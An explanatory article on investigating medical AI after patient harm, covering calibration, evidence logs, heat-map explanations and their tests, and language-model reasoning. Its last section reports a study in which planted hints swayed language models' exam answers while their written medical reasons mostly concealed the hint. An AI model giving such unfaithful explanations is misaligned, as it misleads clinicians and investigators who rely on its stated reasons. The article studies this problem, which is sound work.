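# Explaining and reconstructing the decisions of medical AI after a patient is harmed

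## What a confident output contains and what an investigator needs

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in data about a patient, such as a scan or blood results, and returns a diagnosis, a risk score or advice. Most current tools learned from labelled examples, so no programmer wrote the rules they apply. Many attach a confidence score to each output, a number between 0 and 1 that users often read as the probability that the output is right. Few supply reasoning that a doctor could check. When a patient comes to harm after such an output, hospital investigators, courts, clinicians and families have to reconstruct what the system and the people using it saw, did and could have known.

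These tools are now common, though less so in diagnosis than the headline figures suggest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, had 1,614 AI-enabled devices on its public list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of them runs on a large language model. Radiology has historically accounted for about three-quarters of the list, according to an estimate in Chambers' legal guide *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of American physicians use at least one AI application at work, and another 9% are unsure which ones their practice offers. The survey groups them as 81% "awareness or use", a figure often quoted, including in the Chambers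 guide, as the share who use AI at work. Only 17% use AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The unsure 9% matter because a doctor who does not know which tools are running cannot tell an investigator whether one of them played a part.

### A constructed case

In this invented case, a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at night after a fall. She has a head CT, a stack of X-ray slices through the skull. A detection tool processes the scan and displays "no bleed, 0.98". The doctor on duty sends her home. Two days later she returns, drowsy and confused, and a second scan shows blood pressing on the brain. Her family asks how a result of 98% could be wrong.

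To a computer the scan is a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (setting negative sums to zero, for example) and hands the results to the next layer, which does the same with weights of its own. After many layers a single number remains, usually written *z*. The sigmoid function then squeezes *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

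$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A *z* of 0 gives 0.5. A *z* of 3.9 gives about 0.98, which is what the doctor saw.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the last layer receives only three values, 1.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and that its weights are 2, −1 and 1. Then *z* = 2.4 − 0.5 + 2.0 = 3.9. Another patient's scan might produce the values 0.2, 0 and 3.5, which give *z* = 0.4 + 0 + 3.5 = 3.9. Both scans get a score of 0.98 even though their values inside the network are very different, so an investigator can't work out from the score alone which values produced it.

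An investigator could usefully ask for the items in a simple risk formula with five named inputs (age, blood pressure and so on), because each product shows how much one named factor added. In an image network, the intermediate values have no names, there are too many to read, and each is a mixture of thousands of brightness values. Anyone who holds the weights can inspect every step of the calculation, but no step is a reason in the sense a doctor would mean, such as "no dense area beside the skull".

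Training does not supply the reason either. Developers feed the network scans with known answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to lower a penalty. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the correct answer. It is about 0.02 when that score is 0.98 and about 3.9 when the score is 0.02. Because the penalty depends only on the score and not on how the network arrived at it, a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being medically relevant, lowers the penalty just as well as a sign of bleeding does.

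### What 0.98 promises

Whether a score deserves to be read as a probability depends on its calibration, the match between confidence scores and how often outputs with that score prove right. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of models that classify brain scans, gives the standard definition. A classifier has perfect calibration when, for every score *p*,

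$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where Ŷ is the model's answer, *Y* the true one and P̂ the score. In words: of all the outputs that carry a score of 0.98, 98% are right. To test this, analysts sort past outputs into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. The definition concerns groups of outputs, so one case, however bad, cannot show that a tool was badly calibrated. It also builds in failure. A hospital that receives a thousand "no bleed, 0.98" results a year from a perfectly calibrated tool should expect twenty of them to be wrong, and the woman in the example may simply be one of the twenty.

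A score can also mislead far more than that with nothing broken, because calibration depends on how common the condition is among the patients. The effect is easiest to see with an alarm. Take a well-calibrated tool whose developers trained it on scans of which half showed a bleed. It returns "bleed, 0.98", which means odds of 49 to 1 in favour of a bleed. Before anyone looked at the scan the odds were even, so the whole factor of 49 came from the image. Now a hospital installs the tool where only 2% of scans show a bleed. The odds before looking are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the weight of the evidence:

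$$\frac{1}{49} \times 49 = 1$$

The chance of a bleed is therefore 50%, but the screen still shows 0.98 because the software and its arithmetic haven't changed. Someone who knew the score needed correcting could subtract the logarithm of 49, about 3.89, from *z*, which would lower *z* from 3.9 to almost zero and the sigmoid to about 0.5.

Often nobody recalibrates a model for the population where it will be used. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks for 30 medical image tasks, then removed test data until the most common class outnumbered the rarest by as much as ten to one. Calibration error grew as the class frequencies moved further from those in training. The most popular correction, dividing *z* by a single constant, did not fix this. Reweighting the classes by the ratio of their new frequency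 to their old one, and adding a constant to *z* as well as scaling it, did. The group also reviewed 53 research papers from 2020 to early 2023 that had used the same datasets, and only one mentioned recalibration. Artificially balanced data is also used in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of tools for high blood pressure in the lungs, criticizes algorithms that were validated on such data but meant for screening where fewer than 1% of people have the disease.

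At Stanford, roughly 30% of head CTs from emergency patients show bleeding inside the skull, compared with 15% from inpatients and 5% from outpatients, according to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of tools in clinical use and found that commercial detectors catch about 90% of bleeds and correctly clear about 95% of scans without one. At these rates, an alarm is right 89% of the time in the emergency department and 49% of the time among outpatients.

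A "no bleed" result, by contrast, can be overconfident when a tool calibrated on a population with few bleeds is used on one with many. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* reports bleeds in 9.6% of scans after minor head trauma and 38.4% after major trauma at the same site. If a tool were well calibrated on the minor cases, its "no bleed, 0.98" would mean a 2% chance of a bleed. Among the major cases, the same evidence would mean a chance of nearly 11%. This calculation assumes that bleeds look alike in both groups, which is doubtful because major trauma may well cause larger bleeds that software detects more easily. An investigator should therefore treat the 11% as a reason to ask which patients the developers calibrated the tool on, not as an estimate of one woman's risk.

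A real product's confidence score may not be a probability. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head CTs from the University Hospital of Würzburg. Its score runs from 50% to 100% and combines the case's distance from the decision threshold with a separate estimate of the model's internal uncertainty. Bleeds were present in 35% of patients in the training scans but only 10.6% in the Würzburg scans. The software missed 20 of 314 bleeds, which gives a good false omission rate (the share of cases a system calls normal that are in fact abnormal) of about 0.8%. The team then tried counting every result below 60% confidence as suspicious. This sent 73 more scans to a radiologist but still left 16 bleeds undetected, so rechecking low-confidence results would not have caught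 most of the misses.

Adding more software helps up to a point. Fang's group trained five models to check an FDA-cleared bleed detector whose inner workings they could not see, and treated agreement among the models as a sign of reliability. In 138 of 2,919 imaging studies, all five models agreed with the detector and all six were wrong. Most of these errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble blood, which were difficult for all six to classify.

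### Three questions after harm

The family's question, how a 98% result could be wrong, contains at least three others, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

To establish what happened, an investigator needs records showing whether the tool received the complete scan, which version was running, and whether the words "no bleed, 0.98" appeared on the doctor's screen before the decision to discharge, after it, or not at all. If nobody stored these facts at the time, later expertise cannot replace them.

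An explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output from a particular input. With the same scan, weights and settings, an engineer can normally rerun the calculation and get 3.9 again, but this confirms the output without explaining it. Most tools offered for explaining outputs produce a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the output, such as a heat map laid over the scan. The value of a post hoc explanation depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what drove the output. A heat map can look plausible even if it shows nothing about what drove the output.

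To determine whether the output caused the harm, the investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The first scan may have shown no bleed because there was none yet, so the output "no bleed" was correct. The doctor may have signed the discharge before the result appeared. Or surgeons might have chosen to wait and watch even if they had known about the bleed immediately. In any of these cases, the tool could be badly flawed and still not have caused the injury. A negative result can also do harm less visibly, without any doctor relying on it. Hospitals use many detectors for triage, to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, so a negative result can leave a scan at the bottom of the queue. Courts have their own tests for causation, but all of them depend on facts like these.

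Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A hospital might have a complete record of the night and still not know why *z* came out at 3.9. If nobody kept the input, a researcher might show that the model responds to a scanner artefact but be unable to say whether this woman's scan contained it.

### The evidence

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a medico-legal review by Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), lists the records that parties may need after an adverse event. The list applies well beyond that specialty. Investigators also need the patient's chart and the original images for a fresh reading.

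| Evidence | What it should establish | Question it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | The exact images and data that reached the model, including anything missing or altered on the way | What happened; why this output |
| Model version and settings | The weights and decision threshold in force at that moment | What happened; why this output |
| Output and score | The number computed, and the words or picture on the screen | What happened; causation |
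| Alerts | Whether a warning went out, to whom and when | What happened; causation |
| User actions and overrides | Who opened the result, when, and what they did next | Causation |
| Updates since | Every later change to the software or the equipment around it | Why this output |
| Performance at the time | Error rates and calibration at that site in that period | Why this output |
| Chart and original images | Whether a bleed was visible, and when treatment could still have helped | Causation |

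Santangelo's group add that the logs should be secure, share a common clock and be kept for a defensible period. Without a common clock, the times recorded by the scanner, the AI server and the patient record could be four minutes apart, and nobody could tell whether the doctor saw the result before deciding.

Several of these items, including the input, are harder to obtain than they sound. A hospital archive keeps the whole CT study, but the model may have processed only part of it or an altered version. *State of the AI*, an account of how one institution monitors its own radiology models, describes a program that reads the labels in each image file and decides by rule which images go to which model. A wrong label or a badly written rule could send the wrong series, and the archive would still look complete. The Würzburg software also changes the images it receives. It estimates the position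 of the head and removes the skull before the detection network starts. If that step cut too deep, it could remove a thin layer of blood along with the bone. An investigator could discover this only with a copy of the processed input or enough detail to recreate it exactly.

The output has a similar gap between what the machine computed and what a person saw. The commercial version of the Siemens tool displays "suspected bleeding" for a scan with a suspected bleed and "processing completed" for a negative scan. It does not display a score or the phrase "no bleed". A tired doctor could take "processing completed" for an all-clear, or for a notice that the file had finished loading. An investigator who retrieves only the negative classification from the server would miss that ambiguity, so the display needs its own record.

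Investigators need to treat human readings with the same care. In Würzburg the radiologists missed 15 of the 314 bleeds in their reports, and the software had caught 12 of those 15. So an investigator cannot tell from the original report whether blood was visible on the first scan. Someone who does not know how the case ended should reread the scan, because a bleed is much easier to find when the reader knows where it turned up.

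A manufacturer in the United States can agree an update plan with the FDA in advance and then make the planned changes without a new application, as Chambers explains, so the product name on the invoice does not identify the model that ran on a given night. Equipment matters too. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* classes a new scanner model as a major change that calls for full re-validation, since deep-learning systems are known to react to differences between scanners. Suppose the hospital in the example runs the woman's first scan again six months later and the tool now returns "bleed, 0.71". This may mean the old version was defective, as the family will conclude, but it may equally reflect a lower threshold that also raises many more false alarms, or a change in how the software prepares the image. To tell these explanations apart,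 the investigator needs the old version in working order and an event log, a time-stamped record made each time the model is used, that links that version to the scan.

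## Image classifiers and the heat maps offered as explanations

Even if the hospital in the example kept the scan, the old software and a log linking the two, an investigator would still not know why the network produced its score. The usual tool for explaining an image classifier's score is a heat map, which marks the areas of the image that most influenced the score. Of 127 studies of AI for mouth photographs in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 used some method of explanation, and 31 of those used a heat-map method called Grad-CAM. Chest X-rays are a good test of these maps because researchers have worked out in some detail how chest X-ray classifiers can go wrong.

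### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had few X-rays from infected patients. Many took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then separated the positive X-rays from the negative ones, even the cropping of the image or the style of the letter L or R that marks the patient's side.

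A network in training will use such a difference because it lowers the penalty more reliably than faint shadows in the lungs do. If one style of letter appears on every positive film and on no negative film, each increase in the weight on that letter lowers the penalty, and no training film causes the weight to decrease. The value *z* grows very large, so the model can be most confident in the predictions that have the worst basis. Its scores may look well calibrated if the developers test it on more films from the same two collections, where the letter is just as reliable.

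DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using a type of network that several published COVID-19 detectors had used. Their first dataset paired 408 positive films, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative films from a single American hospital. Their second, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films, all from the Valencia region of Spain. They tested each model on unseen films from the dataset it was trained on and on films from the other dataset.

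The measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive film gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On data from the same source as their training data, the models reached 0.995 and 0.992. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset, so the models lost between 47% and 60% of their margin over guessing. The Spanish data were as confounded as the American mixture. The X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the Spanish positive films but only 5% of the negative ones, and a network can learn to recognise that view.

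The team tested less troubling explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better when the hospital changed. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so infected patients with clear lungs did not cause the gap.

Some of the performance that networks maintained at new hospitals may also have come from shortcuts. They could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam there, and testing at a second hospital does not expose a shortcut that works at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they work, announced that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators". This goes further than the paper, whose heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs.

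Later work suggests that how people assemble the data matters a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that each look for one known shortcut. It reports differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A network that detects sharpness cannot find a text marker, so a clean result covers only the shortcuts someone thought to look for. The problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to one type of network, and adding data does not necessarily fix it, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out.

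### How Grad-CAM turns a score into a picture

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. In the paper's networks, the grid had 14 × 14 cells.

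The first step is to choose the output to explain, say "pneumonia", and take its score *y* before the final squeezing into the range from 0 to 1. For every cell of every feature map, the software then calculates a gradient, the rate at which *y* would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over one map gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

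Here *A*<sup>k</sup> is feature map number *k*, *i* and *j* pick out a cell, and *Z* is the number of cells, 196 in a 14 × 14 grid. A positive weight means that stronger responses from this filter would, on average, raise the pneumonia score. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

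ReLU is the name for that last operation. Finally the software stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it in.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.3. In the corner of the film, where the letter L sits, the filters respond with 4 and 1. The total is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7, so the corner appears bright on the heat map. Over the left lung they respond with 1 and 3, which gives 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. ReLU sets this to zero, so the lung stays dark even though it lowered the score. A dark area can therefore mean either that the area had no effect on the score or that it counted against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values on purpose, because without this step the maps sometimes highlighted objects of other classes.

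The glow over the corner is useful because the letter L there cannot be a sign of disease. A glow over the lung is much harder to interpret. It shows where the score was sensitive to the filters' responses, but not what the filters responded to, which might be fluid, a rib, a tube or the grain of a particular scanner. The grid is also coarse. On a film 2,000 pixels wide, each of the 14 columns covers about 140 pixels, which is wide enough to include a small tumour and several things beside it. The weights also describe only small changes around this one image. Selvaraju and colleagues call them a "partial linearization" of the network, meaning that they treat its later layers as a straight line.

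The "no bleed" result on the woman's head CT is also hard to explain with a heat map, because it applies to the whole scan and no single region has to light up to support it. If the network failed to respond to a thin layer of blood, a map of the "bleed" score will be dark there, as it would be if there were no blood.

### Scrambling the model

A map that explains a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrawing the map each time. By the end, none of the trained weights remained. Grad-CAM maps changed, and so did plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed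 the same throughout.

In a second test, the team trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape had no connection with the label. The maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model.

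Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to get finer detail, also failed. Yet Selvaraju and colleagues had found that it helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both gave the same answer. People may find a picture helpful for reasons that have little to do with how faithfully it represents the network's reasoning.

Which methods pass the test is less settled than the idea of the test. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, repeated the scrambling on chest X-ray models. A method passed if scrambling changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's film would. Grad-CAM passed again, but this time so did Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then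 used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the testers knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided Backprop passed that test too. The paper's larger point is that nobody knows what the correct map would look like for ordinary images.

Heat maps for newer kinds of network can also fail to reflect changes in the model. In a 2026 comparison of models for cattle disease, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images. Maps from a method called LeGrad barely changed, with correlations above 0.93 between the maps made before and after randomisation. Maps that combine gradients with the network's responses, as Grad-CAM does, did change. The paper calls passing such a check "a weak guarantee", since a map can depend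 on the model and still miss the lesion.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers can more easily measure whether a map falls on the disease. Arun and colleagues compared the maps from eight methods, pixel by pixel, with the areas marked as collapsed lung or pneumonia in the datasets. They also tested a very simple baseline, the average of all the marked areas in the earlier films, which is the same whatever the patient's film shows.

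| Method | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heat map (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, and a map scores higher when it covers more of the marked pixels and fewer others. For pneumonia, the fixed average beat every heat map except XRAI, including Grad-CAM. For collapsed lung, Grad-CAM did about as well as the average. So a heat map may land on the right part of the chest simply because pneumonia tends to appear in the same places. XRAI located disease best, but its maps were among those least tied to the network they were meant to explain. When Arun and colleagues scrambled the model, XRAI's maps did not change enough to pass the test.

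The same group trained two networks of identical design from different random starting points and compared their heat maps for the same films. On a scale where 1 means identical, the best heat-map method scored 0.64 for collapsed lung and the worst 0.18, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. So if the manufacturer no longer has the exact weights after an injury and trains a replacement on the same data, the replacement may be just as accurate but yield a different explanation.

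Radiologists disagree about where a shadow ends, so a fair test of heat maps must also measure the radiologists' error rate. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta that tested seven heat-map methods on ten conditions visible on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24% lower than the three radiologists'. For lung lesions, which are often small, it was 76% lower. Grad-CAM outperformed the three radiologists on two conditions, including the dense patches that pneumonia can cause.

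A low overlap score between the heat map and the lesion has two possible causes. The model may have used a shortcut instead of the lesion, and the map shows this accurately, which suggests that the classifier is defective. Or the model may have used the lesion and the map is wrong, which suggests a sound classifier with a defective explanation. The score cannot distinguish these cases, so in a dispute over an injury it does not establish whether the classifier was defective.

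Some developers avoid the problem by building the explanation into the calculation. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) scores separate patches of an X-ray and combines the results, so each patch adds to the total as a named input does in a risk formula. On the ten conditions in the Rajpurkar group's dataset, it reached an AUC of 0.907, against 0.908 for a standard network. Across fourteen conditions the gap was a little larger, at 0.902 against 0.911, and it detected 76% of positive cases, compared with 80% for the standard network. An investigator could see which patch raised the score, but not which feature of the patch raised it.

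### Putting a number on faithfulness

Researchers also try to measure faithfulness directly, by hiding the parts of an image that a map marks as important and checking how much the score changes. In *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) pooled 67 studies of medical images that reported such measures. They found a correlation between marked importance and actual effect on the score of 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP. LIME repeatedly alters parts of the image and fits a simple formula to the changes in the score, while SHAP divides the score among regions using a rule from game theory.

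These averages describe few of the studies well, because by the standard statistic more than 75% of the variation between the studies reflected real differences in what they measured or found. The paper also contradicts itself, putting LIME at 0.81 in its results but LIME and SHAP together at "only 30–40% fidelity" in its discussion. It concludes that explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning in 55–68% of cases. That does not follow from a correlation of 0.54, which is not a count of cases, so a lawyer who quoted the percentage about one patient's scan would be misusing it.

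Tests of heat maps can give odd results. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* revealed chest X-rays bit by bit, starting with the parts the map ranked highest, and tracked how quickly the model's score recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and a random mask scored 0.683, so by this measure, revealing random parts of the image worked better than following the map. The paper advises caution about this metric because its rankings conflicted with other tests and with how the maps looked. A partly hidden X-ray is also unlike anything in the training data, so the hiding itself may be changing the score.

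### Whether clinicians notice a bad reason

A heat map could still protect patients if it let a doctor see that the model had relied on something absurd. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that tested this with written cases. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause of acute respiratory failure in nine patients. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

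Some of the predictions came from a standard model and some from deliberately biased models. The standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with clinicians working unaided. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how these explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Many participants followed the advice anyway, which fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

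The trial's clinicians worked from vignettes, so they could not examine patients or order another test. They were also not radiologists, who might have seen more quickly that a heat map highlighting bone made no sense. The 4.4-point gain came from comparing AI plus explanation with no AI, so it does not measure what the explanation added.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Since the heat map always came last, practice may account for some of that small gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, 15.7% of the total, as having a low risk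 of bias.

One exception is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, in which explanations did make clinicians more accurate. But the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. Agreeing more often would lower their accuracy when the software is wrong, and the study did not test those cases, which are the important ones for an investigator. None of the 14 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) measured how explanations affected the people reading the images.

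A heat map on the screen is therefore poor evidence that a doctor should have known better, even if a hospital argues that the warning was visible. Clinicians in the Jabbour trial could also see such warnings, which did not restore their accuracy.

### Changing the image and running the model again

Investigators can still learn about a classifier despite the weaknesses of heat maps. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps from a method related to Integrated Gradients. Adebayo's group had found that Integrated Gradients maps kept much of their appearance when the model's weights were scrambled. The maps DeGrave's team produced frequently highlighted the L and R markers, the edges of the film and the shoulders. The team treated these results as suspicions and looked for stronger evidence.

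In one study, researchers trained two image generators, one to turn a negative film into a convincing positive and the other to do the reverse. Two further networks were trained to distinguish generated films from real ones, which forced the generators to improve. A separate penalty applied if a film sent through both generators came back different from the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generators produce counterfactual images, in which a patient's film is altered so that it would pass for the other class. The alterations may show what distinguishes the two classes.

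The generators altered the lungs as a radiologist would expect, clouding them to add disease and clearing them to remove it. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness at the image borders. These changes alone showed only how the collections differed, so the team fed the altered films to the classifiers, which reliably switched their answers. The classifiers were therefore using at least some of the changed features.

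To find out which, the team edited films by hand. They swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative film and left the rest of each picture alone. The results are in log odds, the same scale as *z*:

| Film | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −13.86 (about one in a million) | −0.01 (about 50%) |
| Positive | 10.00 (over 99.99%) | 4.37 (about 99%) |

A small piece of lettering moved the model's estimate for the first patient from near certainty of health to an even chance of COVID-19. To check whether any alteration would have a similar effect, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative film's score more than the lettering had, and none lowered the positive film's score as much. Moving the shoulders of another negative film to its top corners raised the log odds of COVID-19 from −11.24 to −4.77. Despite this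 large shift, the model would still have put the chance of COVID-19 below 1%, so positioning alone would not have changed its answer for that patient.

Unlike a heat map, these experiments support the claim that changing only the marker would have changed the score. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* draws this distinction in general terms, stating that heat maps reveal where a model attends and counterfactual methods probe what determines its decision. Lay people also seem to find counterfactual images clearer. In a trial with 118 participants that the 2026 review of clinical impact describes, these images scored higher than two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, however, and greater trust is a benefit only if the model is trustworthy.

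An investigator could run the marker test on a single patient's scan. The test requires the exact image the model received, the version of the model that processed it, and permission to submit edited copies. Unlike Grad-CAM, it does not require access to the weights, so it would work on a commercial product whose manufacturer keeps the network secret. The generators are harder to obtain. Training each one took about a week on one graphics card, which is affordable, but also required large sets of positive and negative films. To search for shortcuts in a manufacturer's training data, an investigator would need that data or a collection with the same flaws.

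## Language models that give written reasons for a diagnosis

Large language models respond to text with text, so they can give reasons in sentences, which a heat map cannot do. Suppose the woman in the example takes a blood thinner and a doctor pastes her notes into such a model. The model might reply that a 71-year-old on a blood thinner needs a head CT after a fall, and the doctor could check each of those facts against her chart. But even if the facts are correct and the advice is sound, the stated reasons may not explain why the model gave that advice.

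### How a model writes a diagnosis

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score of token *i*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that makes the choice more or less predictable.

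Suppose the text ends with "the most likely diagnosis is" and only three tokens are at all likely to come next: "bleed" with a score of 2, "concussion" with 1 and "stroke" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so about one run in three continues with something other than "bleed". At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "bleed" rises to 87%. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a run that continues with "concussion" will usually go on to give reasons for concussion, and these may read just as well as the reasons for a bleed.

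A temperature close to zero makes the software choose the most likely token every time. Answers can still differ, because a server that handles several requests together may round its sums slightly differently, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. Some commercial services don't let customers set the temperature. Other settings also matter, such as the reasoning level that Google Cloud lists for its Gemini models, which defaults to medium for Gemini 4 Carbon and high for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. An event log that holds only the prompt and the product's name may therefore not be enough to repeat a run.

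An investigator who re-enters the original prompt gets another random sample from the model's possible answers, which may differ from the first. The model can advise discharge on the night of the incident and a scan later without any change to the software. The investigator has to run the prompt many times to find out how often the model gives each answer.

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the answer. The trace can influence the answer, which depends on all the earlier text. But that text also includes the patient's notes, and the model can use a detail from them that is missing from the trace. The model also learned from textbooks and case reports in which doctors justify diagnoses in standard ways, so it can write a standard justification regardless of which detail most affected the diagnosis.

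Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025), a short commentary without data, distinguishes reasoning that a model needs from reasoning that it only displays. A model may need to write out intermediate steps to diagnose a puzzling illness. It may not need them to identify an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, in which case it adds an explanation only because it learned to. If that is right, explanations may be least informative in the simplest cases.

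Users often cannot see a model's full reasoning trace. OpenAI hid the raw trace of its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 and showed ChatGPT users a summary. Google and Anthropic adopted summaries for Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 in 2025. Programs that used OpenAI's reasoning models through its older chat interface received the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens, but no reasoning. A summary is also generated text and can omit the sentence that mattered. If a full trace still exists after a patient is injured, the supplier, rather than the hospital, probably has it.

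### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they introduce a known one. They take a question, add a cue that should not count as medical evidence, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the cue caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a cue to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and gave them to three leading models of 2025. The cue was explicit, such as a line stating that the correct answer was option B when it was not.

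| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for their wrong answers, but the hint had caused most of those answers, and a reader could not have learned this from the reasons. Claude's explanations were more open, but the model followed the hint about as often as the others did.

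The test has weaknesses. A model trained to follow instructions may treat "the correct answer is option B" as an instruction, and few real case notes contain such a line. The researchers searched for mentions of the hint with fixed text patterns, which can miss subtle ones. They also checked only the visible answers, so they would have missed any mention of the hint in a hidden reasoning trace. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally write such a trace before answering, while Claude Opus 4.1 does so only on request, which could explain some of the difference between the models.

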